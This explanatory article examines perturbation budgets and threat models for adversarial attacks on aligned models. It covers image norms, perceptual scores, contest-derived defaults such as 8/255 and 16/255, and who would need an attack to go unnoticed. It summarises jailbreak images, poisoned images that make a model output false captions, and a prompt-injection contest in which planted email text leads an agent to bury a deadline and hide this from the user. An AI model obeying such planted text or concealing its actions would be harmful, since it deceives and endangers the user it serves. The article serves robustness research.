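# Perceptibility budgets and realistic threat models for adversarial attacks on aligned models

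## What a perturbation budget is and how it is measured

A perturbation budget is a limit on how far an attacker may alter an input to an AI model. Researchers set the limit before they test a model with altered images, sound or text. They usually write it as one number, ε (epsilon), which is the maximum distance allowed between the original input and the altered one under some measure of distance. The limit is usually meant to keep a person who looks at the picture or listens to the recording from noticing the change. The practice developed in research on image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. Researchers have since applied it to chatbots and other general-purpose models trained to refuse harmful requests. The choice of ε can determine whether such a model is judged safe or unsafe, so it matters whether the usual values match what people notice and what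 real attackers need.

An aligned model is one that its developer has trained to follow certain rules. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text from the internet, trains it further on tasks written as instructions, and then uses people's ratings to steer it towards answers they prefer. Many aligned models also accept pictures. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the picture into the same kind of numbers that represent words, and the language model processes both together. Pictures are convenient for an attacker because pixel values, unlike words, can be changed in tiny steps.

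*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term only for a small alteration of an input that the model had handled correctly. A size limit is part of this narrower definition, but anyone who imposes one under the broader definition has to justify it. For a classifier, a mistake is a wrong label. For aligned models, Carlini and colleagues count harmful behaviour instead, and their experiments used a deliberately crude test in which an attack succeeded if the reply contained a chosen offensive word.

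### The attack as a search

Any such experiment depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence needs a threat model even when its inventors are not thinking of security. Without one, the claim that the defence works is either impossible to disprove by experiment or easy to disprove with almost any experiment.

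An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Similarly, someone attacking an aligned model may want any reply that breaks the rules, or a specific sentence.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model, and the main contrast is between white-box and transfer attacks. A white-box attacker has full access to the target's parameters and computes the alteration on that model, while a transfer attacker computes it on other models and then tries it on the target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adversarial examples can transfer. They built examples against each of six small models that classify handwritten digits and tested them on the other five, which produced error rates from 2% to 87%. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026)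 present a recent transfer attack, SAGA, in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. They computed alterations on openly available models and tested the images on ten target models, five of them closed, aiming to make the target describe the picture as something else. A separate language model scored the attack as successful for 35% of images with Gemini 3 Pro and 68% with GPT-4.1.

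Evaluators tend to prefer white-box tests because these allow the strongest attacks and because a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) adds the practical reason that an attacker who can only query a model may train a substitute, attack it, and transfer the result to the original model.

The permitted actions are where the budget comes in. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of permitted input, from changes that nobody can detect to inputs with no restriction whatever, and a numerical budget is one way of writing such a restriction down. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one. The attack is then a constrained search:

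$$\max_{x'} \; L\big(f(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

Here f is the model and f(x′) is its output for the altered input. L measures how well that output serves the attacker; for an aligned model, it might be the probability of a chosen forbidden reply. The function d measures the distance between the original and altered inputs, and ε is the budget, the largest distance allowed. The altered input must also be valid, so in an image every pixel value must stay between black and white. Some researchers instead fix the output that the attacker wants and look for the smallest change, measured by d, that produces it, which is how Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in 2013. This gives a distance for each input, and a larger average distance means a more robust model.

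Nobody can solve this search exactly for a model of realistic size. If every colour value in a 224×224 picture may move by up to eight steps in either direction, the number of candidate pictures has about 185,000 digits. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) therefore describes an attack as a lower bound on how badly a model can fail. An upper bound requires a mathematical certificate, and no useful one exists for most large models.

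A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks that could use up to 30 tokens. The better one succeeded in 84% of attempts against GPT-2, an old model without alignment training, and in 8% against the aligned model Vicuna. The researchers also constructed cases in which they knew a successful input existed, and the best attacks available at the time still failed to find it. The low success rate against Vicuna may therefore reflect weak attacks rather than effective alignment training.

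### What the limit is for

Three separate purposes stand behind perturbation budgets, and a number that suits one of them may not suit the others.

Papers most readily mention concealment as the purpose of a perturbation budget. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) explains that this purpose assumes each image has a threshold, the just noticeable difference (JND), measured by the researcher's chosen distance d. An observer with typical perception would miss every change smaller than the threshold and notice every change that reaches it. If d does not follow human vision, the budget will allow some changes that people see at once and exclude others that nobody would notice. Using a single ε for a whole collection of images requires a stronger assumption, because in this formulation the threshold may differ from one image to the next.

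A limit on changes to the input can also keep its content intact. Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guidance that the small-change rule for classifiers rests on the assumption that a small change doesn't alter the true category. If the attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. For this purpose, the change need not be invisible, and sometimes it need not even be small. Someone trying to get malware past a detector can rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided it still does its damage. Preserving content matters less with aligned models, because a reply that the developer's rules forbid is a failure whatever the picture now shows. The attacker has to preserve the meaning of a picture or recording only when the attack depends on it.

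A budget also gives researchers a common basis for comparing defences. An attacker with no limits can get past nearly any classifier, even by replacing the picture with a different one, so a test without a budget is little help in judging which defence is better. Schwinn and colleagues point out that such tests were still useful as a check, because if a classifier held up against an unlimited attacker, something was wrong with the attack. They found this check hard to apply to language models because, in early 2025, automated attacks without any limit often failed without considerable manual work. They also observed that research on classifiers had settled on standard limits while research on language models had none, which made results hard to compare.

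When ε is used to compare results, it hardly matters whether anybody would notice a change of that size, as long as everyone uses the same ε. Carlini and colleagues defend the standard limits on roughly these grounds. They call the resulting threat model highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but they expect a model that fails within it to fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands attacks within these limits may still fail under those conditions.

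### Norms and decibels

For pictures, d is most often a norm. A program stores a picture as a list of n numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour picture. Image files commonly use whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions such as 8/255. Subtracting the original from the altered picture gives a list of differences, v, and the p-norm of that list is

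$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 2 gives the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the largest change dominates the sum, giving the L∞ norm, which is the size of that change. The L0 norm is, by convention, the number of values that differ. On the 0-to-1 scale, turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white is a change of 1 under all three norms. For L0 in colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, while other researchers count each colour value separately, which can triple the figure.

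An L∞ budget limits how much each input value may change but not how many values may change, which helps attackers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves all n values by ε in the direction of their weights' signs, the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, although the L∞ norm stays at ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, the worst-case shift is √n times the typical random shift, or 388 times for a 224×224 colour picture. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen a similar gap with handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left a model right about half the time, while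 adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought its accuracy to zero.

The convention of small changes dates from this early work on image classification. Szegedy and colleagues were struck that a network which recognised objects well could fail on a picture that looked the same as one it got right, so they searched for the smallest L2 change that would cause such a failure. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a limit on each pixel because an 8-bit image file discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to one. For handwritten digits, though, they used a budget of 0.25, arguing that people can still read the result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes the permitted changes as a set chosen to capture perceptual similarity, works with L∞, and leaves fuller notions of similarity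 to future research. Carlini and Wagner had taken much the same approach a year earlier, remarking that no distance metric perfectly measures what people see.

Engineers have an older habit of measuring distortion in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences, and compares it with the largest value that a pixel can take:

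$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

MAX is 255 for 8-bit values, or 1 after scaling. A higher PSNR means less distortion. The MSE is the squared L2 norm divided by n, so for a fixed image size, PSNR can be calculated directly from the L2 norm, and reporting both adds no information.

For sound, the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which in decibels is 10 log₁₀(power of the original signal / power of the added noise). Noise with a tenth of the signal's amplitude gives 20 dB, and noise with a hundredth gives 40 dB. The SNR is relative to the actual recording, not the loudest possible one, so if the speaker talks at half the amplitude and the noise stays the same, the SNR drops by about 6 dB.

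### One picture, several budgets

A 224×224 colour picture, a common input size for vision models and the one Kwak and colleagues use, holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the perturbation's L2 norm is largest when every value moves by the full 8/255. The norm is then (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2, and the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/8), or about 30.1 dB. Each doubling of the budget doubles the largest possible L2 norm and reduces the lowest possible PSNR by 6 dB.

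| Alteration | Values changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 4/255 | 150,528 | 6.1 | 0.016 | 36.09 dB |
| Every value by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 | 30.07 dB |
| Every value by 16/255 | 150,528 | 24.3 | 0.063 | 24.05 dB |
| A black 7×7 square turned white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 | 30.10 dB |

The last row of the table has nearly the same L2 norm and PSNR as the 8/255 row, but the two images look very different. In the 8/255 image, a faint grain covers the whole picture. In the other, a square of 49 of the 50,176 pixels has changed from black to white, and the rest is untouched. An L2 budget of 12.2 permits both changes. An L∞ budget of 8/255 permits only the grain, and an L0 budget of 150 values permits only the square. The choice of norm therefore determines what kind of alteration the attacker will produce, as well as how much.

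L2 budgets also can't be compared directly between pictures of different sizes. An L2 limit of 1.5 on a 224×224 colour picture allows an average (root-mean-square) change of about 1/255 per value, the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. On a 32×32 colour picture, a size common in older research, the same limit allows about 7/255.

The table gives maximum L2 and minimum PSNR values, which a real attack need not reach. SAGA ran under a 16/255 limit, and its images had an average PSNR of 29.65 dB. That corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.033, or about 8.4/255, roughly half of what the budget allowed. The same arithmetic can help check published figures. In the same comparison, Kwak and colleagues list an earlier attack, X-Transfer, at 12.73 dB. An image within 16/255 of its original cannot have a PSNR below 24.05 dB, so either X-Transfer had a looser limit or the comparison included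 some other difference between the two images, such as a crop.

### Scores meant to follow perception

Image engineers knew long before anyone attacked a neural network that distortions with equal L2 norms can look very different. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210 on the 0-to-255 scale. All five versions therefore had a PSNR of 24.9 dB, close to the lowest that a 16/255 budget allows. The slightly brighter version and the one with stretched contrast still looked good, but the blurred version, the heavily compressed one and the one with scattered black and white specks looked much worse.

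Their remedy was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch on average brightness, contrast, and the pattern left once brightness and contrast have been evened out. Identical pictures score 1. The brightened boat scored 0.99, the contrast-stretched one 0.92, the speckled one 0.77, the blurred one 0.71 and the compressed one 0.69. But SSIM measures quality, and Wang and colleagues note that a viewer easily sees the difference between the contrast-stretched boat and the original. A high SSIM means that the structure of the scene has survived, so it is better evidence that the content is intact than that nobody would notice a change.

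A later score, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), compares pictures by the activations they produce in a neural network. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) noted that blurring a picture changes it greatly to the eye but only slightly in L2. They found that the activations of networks trained to classify pictures track human judgments of similarity better than L2 or SSIM does. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, describes the calculation. A program feeds both pictures through the network and records the activations at several layers (five for the network VGG16). It multiplies each channel by a learned weight, takes the L2 difference between the two pictures' activations, averages over the area of the picture, and adds up the layers to give a score, where zero means no difference.

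The weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgments on 64×64 pixel patches, mostly by asking which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. As a check, they also showed people two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether the patches were the same. This second task measures much more directly whether a person would notice a perturbation.

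LPIPS is a questionable measure of how visible an adversarial perturbation is, because it relies on the kind of network that adversarial examples fool. Goodfellow and colleagues described the underlying problem in 2014, before LPIPS existed. If two images that look the same to a person have quite different representations inside a network, then the distance between those representations is a flawed measure of how different the images look. LPIPS scores can also be inconsistent with other metrics. In the comparison by Kwak and colleagues, the attacks X-Transfer and AnyAttack differ widely in PSNR (12.73 against 25.03 dB) and SSIM (0.35 against 0.67), but their LPIPS values are almost equal (0.35 and 0.34), so judging by LPIPS alone, they would seem equally visible.

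For speech, researchers often report short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which Taal, Hendriks and colleagues designed for work on noise reduction in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech* (2011). STOI divides the clean and altered recordings into short segments, splits each segment into frequency bands, and measures how closely the changes in loudness in one recording match those in the other. A high score predicts that listeners will make out the words. But listeners can make out words through an obvious hiss, so a high score is very weak evidence that they won't suspect the recording was altered.

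## Which attackers need to go unnoticed

Whether it matters that someone hears the hiss depends on who is attacking and why. This point is central to Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 critique of the field. They examined more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the same rules: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε under some p-norm. Many of these papers cited security as a motivation, but few mentioned a real system that might be attacked, and almost none discussed one at length. Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should give readers at least one convincing example of an attacker who would have to follow them, and they then looked for such examples themselves.

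### Five sets of rules

Their classification depends on where the attacker's input comes from and what a person must still see or hear in the result.

| Permitted input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that leaves its content intact | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
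| Non-suspicious input | Supply anything that a person would take for a real input | Slipping a command to a voice assistant while someone is listening |
| Content-constrained input | Supply anything that carries a required message or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, a pirate streams the match to people who haven't paid, and a program checks the stream against the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already use tricks of this kind. In a variant, someone posts compromising pictures of another person and wants to get them past an automatic filter. These viewers neither help nor oppose the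 attacker, but they must still be able to recognise the victim.

Attacks on voice assistants come closer to requiring concealment. An attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement to make a device in the home unlock a door or buy something. Gilmer and colleagues point out that concealment matters here only if someone is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who accepts the spoken confirmation probably wouldn't mind the command sounding odd either. Even with a listener present and a silent device, the sound only has to seem ordinary, and the attacker can compose it from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues left open how much less suspicious a listener would find a nearly perfect copy of a clean recording than a short burst of unintelligible noise.

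For the first row of the table, they were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They accepted that subtlety helps an attacker, who can more easily deny a subtle attack and may be able to use it for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one, or start from a different input.

They applied the same test to other researchers' examples. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. A driver trying to evade speed cameras gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because people can review the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable in any photograph works better.

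Even if there were a convincing case of an attacker who needs to go unnoticed, a norm would be a poor way to express that requirement. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most pictures it is a large change under every p-norm. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for one.

The claim is limited because it is based on a search by five people in 2018, mostly among classifiers. They acknowledged that a suitable case might appear later, and they did not object to research on small changes as long as the research did not claim to improve security.

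### Who could notice an attack on an aligned model

Carlini and colleagues (2023) separate attacks on aligned models by who carries them out. A malicious user wants the model to break its developer's rules, as in a jailbreak. A malicious third party plants material that an honest user's model will read, as in a prompt injection.

They say there is "no need" for a malicious user's attack to be stealthy. The only person who sees the image is the one who made it, so the changes to its pixels need no limit. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made jailbreak images both with no limit, starting from random noise, and with an L∞ limit, starting from a photograph of a panda. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still says that attacks must bound the pixel changes to keep them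 imperceptible, which makes little sense when only the attacker sees the image.

A jailbreaking user may still have to get past software. Schwinn and colleagues list input filters, detectors that check replies for harm, and monitoring of how many requests a user sends. Software that checks images reads the pixel values directly, so it may detect a change too faint for people to see and let a garish picture through. A limit based on human eyesight therefore does not describe what this attacker has to avoid.

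The case for small budgets is strongest when the attacker is a malicious third party. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) describes this scenario. The attacker publishes a slightly altered picture, and an honest user asks a model to describe it. The picture looks normal and the model is usually reliable, so the user believes the false caption or follows the link in it. Schlarmann and Hein chose limits of 1/255 and 4/255 because they expected the user to notice larger changes.

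The attacks targeted OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters, and used full access to its weights. At a limit of 1/255, an attack of 500 steps made the model output "Please reset your password" for 52% of pictures, but a longer false claim about vaccination for only 4%. In a smaller test at the same limit, increasing the number of steps from 500 to 5,000 raised the success rate from 56% to 83%.

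This scenario only partly fills the gap in the table. The picture is a non-suspicious input, because the user must find nothing odd about it but has usually never seen the original. The attacker can therefore choose or create any picture that looks ordinary, and faint grain might pass for poor compression. The stricter rule would apply if the user knew the original well, as with a company's logo, or if someone compared the two files.

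The model's reply can also reveal the attack, for example if a user asks for a caption for a photograph of horses and the model asks them to reset a password. A blind user who relies on the model to describe pictures, a use that Carlini and colleagues mention, could not see any alteration to the image, however large.

The scenario doesn't determine the limit either. *VisInject* (2026) also assumes an honest user who uploads a picture whose pixels someone else controls, but it sets the limit at 16/255, as one of two constraints meant to make the attack "realistic rather than merely possible". That is sixteen times Schlarmann and Hein's smaller limit, for much the same attacker and victim. Choosing between these limits requires evidence about which changes people can see.

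When a model acts as an agent, the user may never look at the planted material. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest built around this situation. Contestants wrote text for one fixed place in an email, file or web page that an agent would read during a task. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message tells the assistant to mark an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Contestants had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing this. Software checked the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and a language model scored the reply in 34.

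The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues caution that the rates do not show how often real attacks would succeed. The contest shows that concealment can be a condition on the model's output. A limit on how far the planted text departs from an original would not capture that condition.

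People who want to get banned material past a moderation model need readers to get the message, but it doesn't matter if readers notice that a picture has been altered. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020) gives the example of an extremist group whose posts combine words and pictures. If any post with the group's message will do, the input is content-constrained, but if the group needs to circulate one particular photograph, the change has to be content-preserving.

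Some people use the same techniques to protect their own pictures. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) lists making CAPTCHAs harder for machines, hiding faces from recognition software and keeping images out of AI training. The owner of a picture has no reason to hide the change but wants to keep it small, because a portrait covered in visible noise is not much use. The limit is how much damage the owner will accept, and that may be well above the smallest change a viewer could detect.

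### Measuring the worst case without an attacker

One reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that an experiment needs a plausible attacker only if its purpose is to help stop a real one. The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues gives that purpose and two other common reasons for testing robustness: to learn how badly a system can behave in the worst case, and to measure how far machines still are from human abilities.

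Their argument for worst-case testing uses the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search might find the failure, and if a powerful search finds nothing, chance events are unlikely to cause a failure either. Finding a failure is much weaker evidence that chance events will cause one. Random noise is far less effective than a deliberate change of the same size, so a failure that a search finds with a change of 1/255 may never happen by accident.

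In 2023, Carlini and colleagues applied this reasoning to aligned models. They were mostly unconcerned with any particular adversary and looked for any valid input that would produce the forbidden output. They therefore allowed an arbitrarily large ε in their image attacks. They saw "no inherent reason" to keep the distortion small, but still reported its size to show how easy the attacks were.

That choice weakens the worst-case argument for small budgets. Because a forbidden reply counts as a failure whatever the input, the worst case covers every possible input, and a budget excludes most of them. Testing with a small ε shows how small a change can break the model, which is useful, particularly for comparing models, but doesn't measure the worst case.

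### Comparing results without a limit

The other main defence of budgets is that they make results comparable, which is difficult in research on large language models (LLMs) without them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that LLM security research now studies problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Work on classifiers had a simple rule, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and even the problem defined by that rule remains largely unsolved after a decade.

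Rando and colleagues explain why jailbreaks have no equivalent rule. A harmful reply is unacceptable after any prompt, so there is no natural starting text to measure distance from. Researchers therefore almost always leave the attacker unlimited, which makes it unclear what should count as an attack. Someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence will get it back, but learns nothing and exposes no new weakness.

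Jailbreak methods are also hard to compare on a single scale. One attacker uses role play, another appends gibberish, and a third writes an extremely long prompt. An attacker who has the model's weights can retrain it or remove parts of it. Retraining would make no sense as an attack on a classifier, since anyone can ruin its accuracy that way, but a jailbreaker doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities if it produces the forbidden material. Rando and colleagues reviewed six research areas and listed the difficulty of bounding the attacker as a problem in five of them, including jailbreaks and prompt injection.

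Limiting the attacker would solve only part of the problem. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may be testing a different system.

They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A vaguely defined attack can be valuable for exposing a vulnerability if the potential harm is clear. For advancing scientific understanding, they favour narrow, formal problems. They mention that researchers could have restricted jailbreaks to prefixes of a fixed length or to bounded edits of a sentence. These limits would make attacks comparable without requiring any claim about what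 a person notices.

Schwinn and colleagues seek comparability mainly through the attacker's goal. They suggest testing narrow behaviour, such as obeying an explicit instruction to use slurs, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. They also propose training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a secret trigger. The researcher can then judge the reply without another model, and knows that a successful input exists, so any failure is due to the attack. They also call for shared evaluation tools. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research on language models that cites their paper, partly meets this need.

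These proposals narrow the case for perceptibility budgets. Researchers who want comparable results need a fixed task and a clear measure of success, but they can limit an attacker's tokens or computation instead of how perceptible the attack is. Perceptibility limits may be popular partly because they are convenient. According to *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, researchers may like small changes partly because one short equation defines them and researchers don't need to know anything about the application.

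Schwinn and colleagues raise the main objection to their own position, which is that simplified tests can widen the gap between research and real threats and create a false sense of security. They give the example of rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, which was enough to jailbreak most leading models at the time. People discovered this weakness, which automated attacks had missed.

### What follows from failing or passing

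Suppose a model produces a forbidden reply after a change of 1/255. In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues expected such a model to fail under realistic conditions too, since an attacker who is free to make any change can make this small one. This holds only if the real attacker can do everything the simulated one can. But tests with small budgets often grant powers that real attackers lack, such as access to the weights and exact control of every pixel.

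*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) presents an attack with a perturbation budget at or below 4/255 and warns evaluators against treating smaller budgets as safe. The attack needs white-box access, and the researchers had not tested whether it transfers to other models or survives re-encoding of the image file, so they say it applies mainly to open-weight models that receive images directly. That still leaves many targets. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can prepare an image on a known open model and use it against any system with the same vision encoder, so access to the encoder alone may be enough.

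A failure at a small budget also doesn't show that the attack makes anyone less safe. If a user can get the same reply by rewording a request, the altered picture gives them nothing new. Similarly, a subtle attack on a stop sign adds little when anyone can knock the sign over. An altered picture matters more when the attacker is a third party who controls the picture but not the user's request.

Passing the test supports even weaker conclusions. In 2018, the best defence for handwritten digits had withstood every published attack within its L∞ limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digits readable, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a single line across the picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. Similarly, a vision-language model that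 withstands faint noise may still obey instructions written across a picture in plain letters.

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change within a given distance of an input will alter the model's answer, but this does not remove the problem. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that a certificate doesn't show that the original answer was right. An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, and a classifier that always gives the same answer gets one for every input. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. For an aligned model, a certificate around a holiday photograph would rule out failures near that photograph, but a jailbreaking user has no reason to start from that image.

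Defences can also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues described an attacker who alters nothing and submits normal inputs until the model errs. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point in a separate passage. He thought the number of errors mattered less for security than whether attackers could find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He wanted developers to weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness based on where they expect to use the model. In one comparison he cited, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the tested kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. To make that choice, developers need to estimate how often such attacks occur, which a robustness score at a fixed ε does not measure.

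## The budgets that attack papers choose and how they justify them

Researchers often take their way of measuring perturbations from earlier papers. In 2019, Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them used pixel norms. Of those 27, about 20% (around five papers) assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, about 50% (13 or 14) used norms because other papers did, and the rest (eight or nine) gave no justification.

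The survey takes up a few lines in the introduction to a paper about an experiment on what viewers notice. Sen and colleagues say that each of the 27 papers had more than 100 citations, but they don't list the papers or explain how they found them or decided which reason a paper had given. Highly cited papers tend to be older and better known. Even if the 32 papers had been a random sample, the true share using norms could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%, and the share of norm users who were following others could be from a third to two thirds.

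The survey can't show how common these habits were across the field, and it predates attacks on aligned models. It also covers only the choice of norm, not the value of ε. But it shows that a dozen or so influential papers had adopted norms by imitation, and later researchers copy influential papers.

*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) repeats the figures and adds that many researchers readily admit to choosing norms for mathematical convenience. The lack of evidence that norms match perception matters most when a paper calls its altered images imperceptible.

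### How 8/255 and 16/255 became defaults

The limit of 16/255 comes largely from a public contest. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, which Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Teams submitted attacks or defences, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 photographs. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), by the team that won both attack tracks, reports that the organisers set the perturbation size between 4 and 16 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

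*CAAD 2018* (2018) gives the same range when describing the competition rules and explains that the limit was meant to keep distortions visually imperceptible. The organisers picked the value at test time and passed it to each program, so teams had to prepare for the whole range. The winning targeted attack used two models to compute changes smaller than 8 levels and five models for larger ones.

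Researchers soon began using the top of the range on its own. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the defence that finished first among 107 teams. Its inventors trained it on 14 kinds of attack, all at 16 levels. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) called 16/255 the "competition distortion bound". It used 32/255, twice the contest's maximum, for targeted attacks. It described the perturbations at both limits as imperceptible, based on sample pictures.

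The limit of 8/255 dates back at least to 2017, when *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used it for colour photographs only 32 pixels wide. Three years later, Sen and colleagues described it as commonly used and cited two papers, one of them a 2018 study by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. When Sen's group ran their own experiment with viewers, they found the limit too strict for one kind of alteration and too loose for another. An L∞ limit does not depend on resolution, so researchers can apply the same number to much larger pictures.

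A contest can also score defences without fixing a limit on the size of the perturbation. In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, the organisers scored each defence by the smallest change that made it fail. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the winning entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. This kind of score still depends on the choice of norm, but nobody has to decide in advance which value of ε is realistic.

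### The limits in recent attacks on vision-language models

Both defaults are still in use. Kwak and colleagues ran their 2026 attack at 16/255 on 1,000 pictures from the 2017 contest's dataset. They call the L∞ constraint standard and say it is meant to keep the changes imperceptible. *VisInject*, also from 2026, uses 16/255 as well.

In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) present a jailbreak that alters an image so that the model pays less attention to its safety instructions. Their default budget is 16/255, which they describe as a balance between effectiveness and imperceptibility. However, they doubled it to 32/255 when they tested the separate parts of their method and when they transferred images to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

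*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses 8/255 for its main results, justified only as a standard L∞ budget. It also reports tests at 2/255, 4/255 and 16/255. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* stays at or below 4/255. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) sets no limit in its main experiments.

Six papers are far too few to show how common each budget is. But even among these, one team's standard budget is half of another's, and none of the stated reasons would be enough for a newcomer to decide which to use.

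### Perceptual scores as evidence of invisibility

Some researchers justify their budget by measuring the altered images afterwards. Li and colleagues call their images at 16/255 "visually indistinguishable" from the original, citing an SSIM of 0.990, and take this score and a PSNR of 28.2 dB as a sign of high perceptual similarity. They describe the change at 32/255 as subtle. They report no test with viewers, so these descriptions rest on the scores and a few sample pictures.

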